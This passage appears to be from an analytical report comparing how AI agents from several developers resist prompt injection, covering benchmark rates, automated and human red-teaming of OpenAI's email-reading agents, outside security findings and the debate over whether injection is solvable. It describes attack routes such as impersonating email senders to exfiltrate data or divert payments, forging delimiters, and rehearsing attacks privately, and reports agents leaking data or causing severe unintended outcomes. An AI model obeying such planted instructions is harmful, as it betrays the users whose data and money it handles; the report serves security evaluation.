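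An agent's overall score can also be low even when attacks succeed more often on the type of work that browsing involves. Anthropic breaks down Fable 5.1's overall 1.0% by type of work. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The 4.1% is the most relevant figure for someone choosing a model to click through websites.

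Gray Swan's benchmark also did not predict the browser results. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had the best score so far on an external Gray Swan injection benchmark. Mythos 5 also did well on the July version, with an attack success rate of 2.6%, but nearly 30% of attempts succeeded against it in Anthropic's browser test. Sonnet 5's attack success rate was more than twice that of Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan set, but only about one-thirtieth as high in the browser.

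### Attacks on OpenAI's dots

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, are an obvious target because they keep reading new email without being asked. OpenAI tested them with an internal version of GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-Red had access to the user's task, the dot's tools and the rules for when the dot had to ask for confirmation. It used emails with realistic senders to try to make dots reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments.

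In the first test, each dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. OpenAI ran this test 100 times, and none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots often flagged suspicious requests for review and told or asked the user before doing anything risky.

In the second test, GPT-Red wrote an email, revised it based on the dot's response, and sent the new version to a fresh dot that had not seen the earlier ones. OpenAI ran 100 chains of these revisions, for a total of 2,638 attempts, and none succeeded.

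These are good results, but the 16,600 emails were not independent trials, because the emails in each run shared one dot and one context, and the same attacker wrote all of them. If we count runs instead of emails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3%. The same bound applies to the 100 chains. Dots may also resist GPT-Red better than they resist other attackers, because OpenAI trained their model on GPT-Red's attacks.

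Human testers tried a wider range of approaches, impersonating colleagues, online marketplaces and other AI agents in calendar, shopping and business tasks as well as email. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and generally did not send data to outside addresses. Every attempt to add an outsider to an internal meeting failed.

The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. The attacks typically took a lot of preparation and were often hard to repeat. They also needed either a user who had given the dot very broad permission or advanced techniques spanning several services. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The new policy dealt with the problems in those scenarios. OpenAI launched dots while still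 working on known vulnerabilities, which it judged acceptable because they were hard to exploit.

The human testers' findings show that the automated result, no successes in 16,600 attacks, did not capture everything that could go wrong. They do not prove that people are better attackers, because GPT-Red could attack only through email and the people had more routes available. OpenAI also does not say whether it ran the automated tests before or after tightening the policy.

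OpenAI also tested dots' contact with other agents by repeating its test with a simulated message board that contained improper instructions. No dot engaged with the board. In a harder version of OpenAI's workplace tests, dots caused severe unintended outcomes in 0.84% of cases. A dot's owner may therefore have as much reason to worry about misunderstandings as about malicious email.

### What developers leave unpublished

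In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the injection tests that four developers had published for their main models.

| Developer and model | Injection tests published | Rates for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One internal test with known attacks on connected services | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | None | No |
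| Meta, Llama models | AgentDojo | No |

Google published research on defending Gemini in 2025 and has described Chrome's protections in detail. But VentureBeat found no prompt-injection score in the safety documents for the Google models then on sale, so buyers can read how Chrome's defences work but not how often they fail.

OpenAI has since published some of the missing results. Its September card for Astra includes Gray Swan's results for up to 15 attempts, as well as the tests of dots. It still doesn't include a separate injection rate for browsing or, as Anthropic's results do, a comparison of the same agent with and without the product's safeguards. For the human tests of dots, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the testers made or how many succeeded. All these results are for GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

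Anthropic publishes the most, but its browser results are also incomplete because they show how many attacks auto mode stopped but not how many harmless tasks it interrupted.

Some of the available figures for Google and Meta come from a competitor, Anthropic. Gray Swan measured the 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and the 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, but Anthropic published them in its own system cards, where its models ranked first. The scores also apply to models reached through a public service, so they are weak evidence of how a finished product such as Gemini in Chrome, which has its own limits on sites and actions, would perform.

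### Outside tests of released products

Outside researchers often find flaws that a model's score on injection benchmarks would not reveal. Trail of Bits treats an agentic browser as a set of zones with different levels of trust. Tools that fetch pages, read files, search the browsing history or send requests move data between zones, and weak controls can let data go where nobody intended. The company sorts these failures into four classes, only one of which is injection, where untrusted material enters the conversation. A model could therefore resist every planted instruction in a benchmark while the browser around it still had flaws in the other three classes.

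GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on OpenAI's Connectors test, but attackers succeeded against it 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's July set, and ChatGPT Atlas leaked private data in most of Wang and colleagues' runs while using the model. The three tests used different tasks and attacks, so the results do not contradict each other, but a customer who had seen only the Connectors score would have had no warning of the leaks in Atlas.

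Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports injection flaws in two products that few people would think of as browsing agents, Mozilla's Tabstack and Cotypist. Brave notified both makers before publication. Brave argues that a model running on the user's own computer is as exposed as one in the cloud if it reads untrusted text. Brave has an interest in such findings because its browser competes with Mozilla's, but its argument about local models does not depend on that interest.

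Vendors' responses seem to depend on whether the researcher demonstrates a complete theft. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak but declined the University of Washington's Atlas report, which did not include a full injection attack. Under such a policy, a structural weakness can remain until someone finds an injection that exploits it.

### How the test rates relate to the live web

Developers' tests measure what happens once a capable attacker has put text in front of an agent, but not how often that happens. The largest scan of the public web found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. If all of those instructions succeeded as often as the attacks in Anthropic's browser test did against an unprotected Opus 4.8, an agent that opened pages at random would be hijacked about once in every 390,000 pages.

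The figure for ordinary browsing is probably lower, because few of those instructions were meant to steal anything. But agents open pages related to their task rather than random ones, and a seller who wants to influence a dehumidifier comparison will plant text on pages about dehumidifiers.

The scan did not cover email. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners, and that the message can compromise any vulnerable agent that summarises those inboxes. The chance of meeting an attack may therefore be tiny for a logged-out research agent but close to certain for an agent that reads the email of a company an attacker has targeted.

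### Nearly solved or never solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the model's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios a big deal, given that OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The article also noted that Opus 5 achieved this result only with auto mode on, and that Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 without it.

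The best evidence on this side is how quickly the models have improved. Anthropic published its system cards for Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 and Opus 5 in late July. In July's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded less than an eighth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models improved too, with the attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark less than a third as high for Astra as for Sol. Auto mode stopped nearly all the attacks that got past four quite different models, which suggests that it does not depend on one model's strengths.

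The security expert Bruce Schneier, a prominent critic, has acknowledged the progress. In August 2025, he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks, and that most developers seemed to be pretending the problem did not exist (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eleven months later, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) credited the model with doing better. Better resistance still falls far short of security, but this assessment is much more favorable than his earlier verdict on the field.

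The argument that nobody can fully solve the problem is based on how language models mix instructions with data. In a 2025 essay that Willison quotes, Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that security requires boundaries, which LLMs break down. They argue that each proposed remedy gives attackers something new to imitate or attack. Attackers can forge delimiters, claim a higher rank in an instruction hierarchy, or fool a second model that checks the first.

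This argument is especially relevant to agents with long memories, such as dots. An injection remains if the developer keeps the agent's history, and it can survive when the agent summarises that history to save space. Clearing the history also erases what the agent has learned. OpenAI's tests covered part of this risk, because each dot in the first test read 166 attack emails in one run, but they did not cover a dot that had worked for the same person for a year.

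David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise doubts that prompt injection will ever go away entirely, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that making models more robust cannot be enough on its own. When Anthropic published a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it wrote that no browser agent was immune and that a 1% rate was still a meaningful risk.

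The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument from the mechanism shows why nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every attack, but not how often attacks will succeed. It applies equally to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet their attack success rates in the browser test differed by a factor of eight. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often attacks succeed, as well as that no one can guarantee resistance.

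Test results only show how well an agent resists the attacks of the time. Opus 4.5's low attack success rate, for example, rose sharply in a later test with new attacks. Similarly, Gray Swan has trained a stronger version of its automated attacker for coding agents, using longer training and more varied attacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that this version has high success rates. Anthropic considers this a stress test that gives the attacker unrealistic advantages, but it will use the new version for its main coding benchmark from now on.

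The disagreement is therefore about whether auto mode and the newest models can withstand attacks designed specifically for them. The July browser test cannot settle this if its attacks date from Opus 4.7. A long public bounty for attacks on the complete product would be much more informative, particularly if Anthropic reported the results by scenario and included failed attempts.

How much a real attacker can practice also matters. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality in this respect, because outsiders do not know exactly how a target has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a company with its own instructions and tools, but weaker for a consumer product that anyone can subscribe to. An attacker can rehearse on their own account, where failed attempts never reach the victim, and send only the version that worked.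 Against Opus 5 without auto mode, attacks in the 11 vulnerable scenarios succeeded about two times in five, so a rehearsed attack might well work again.
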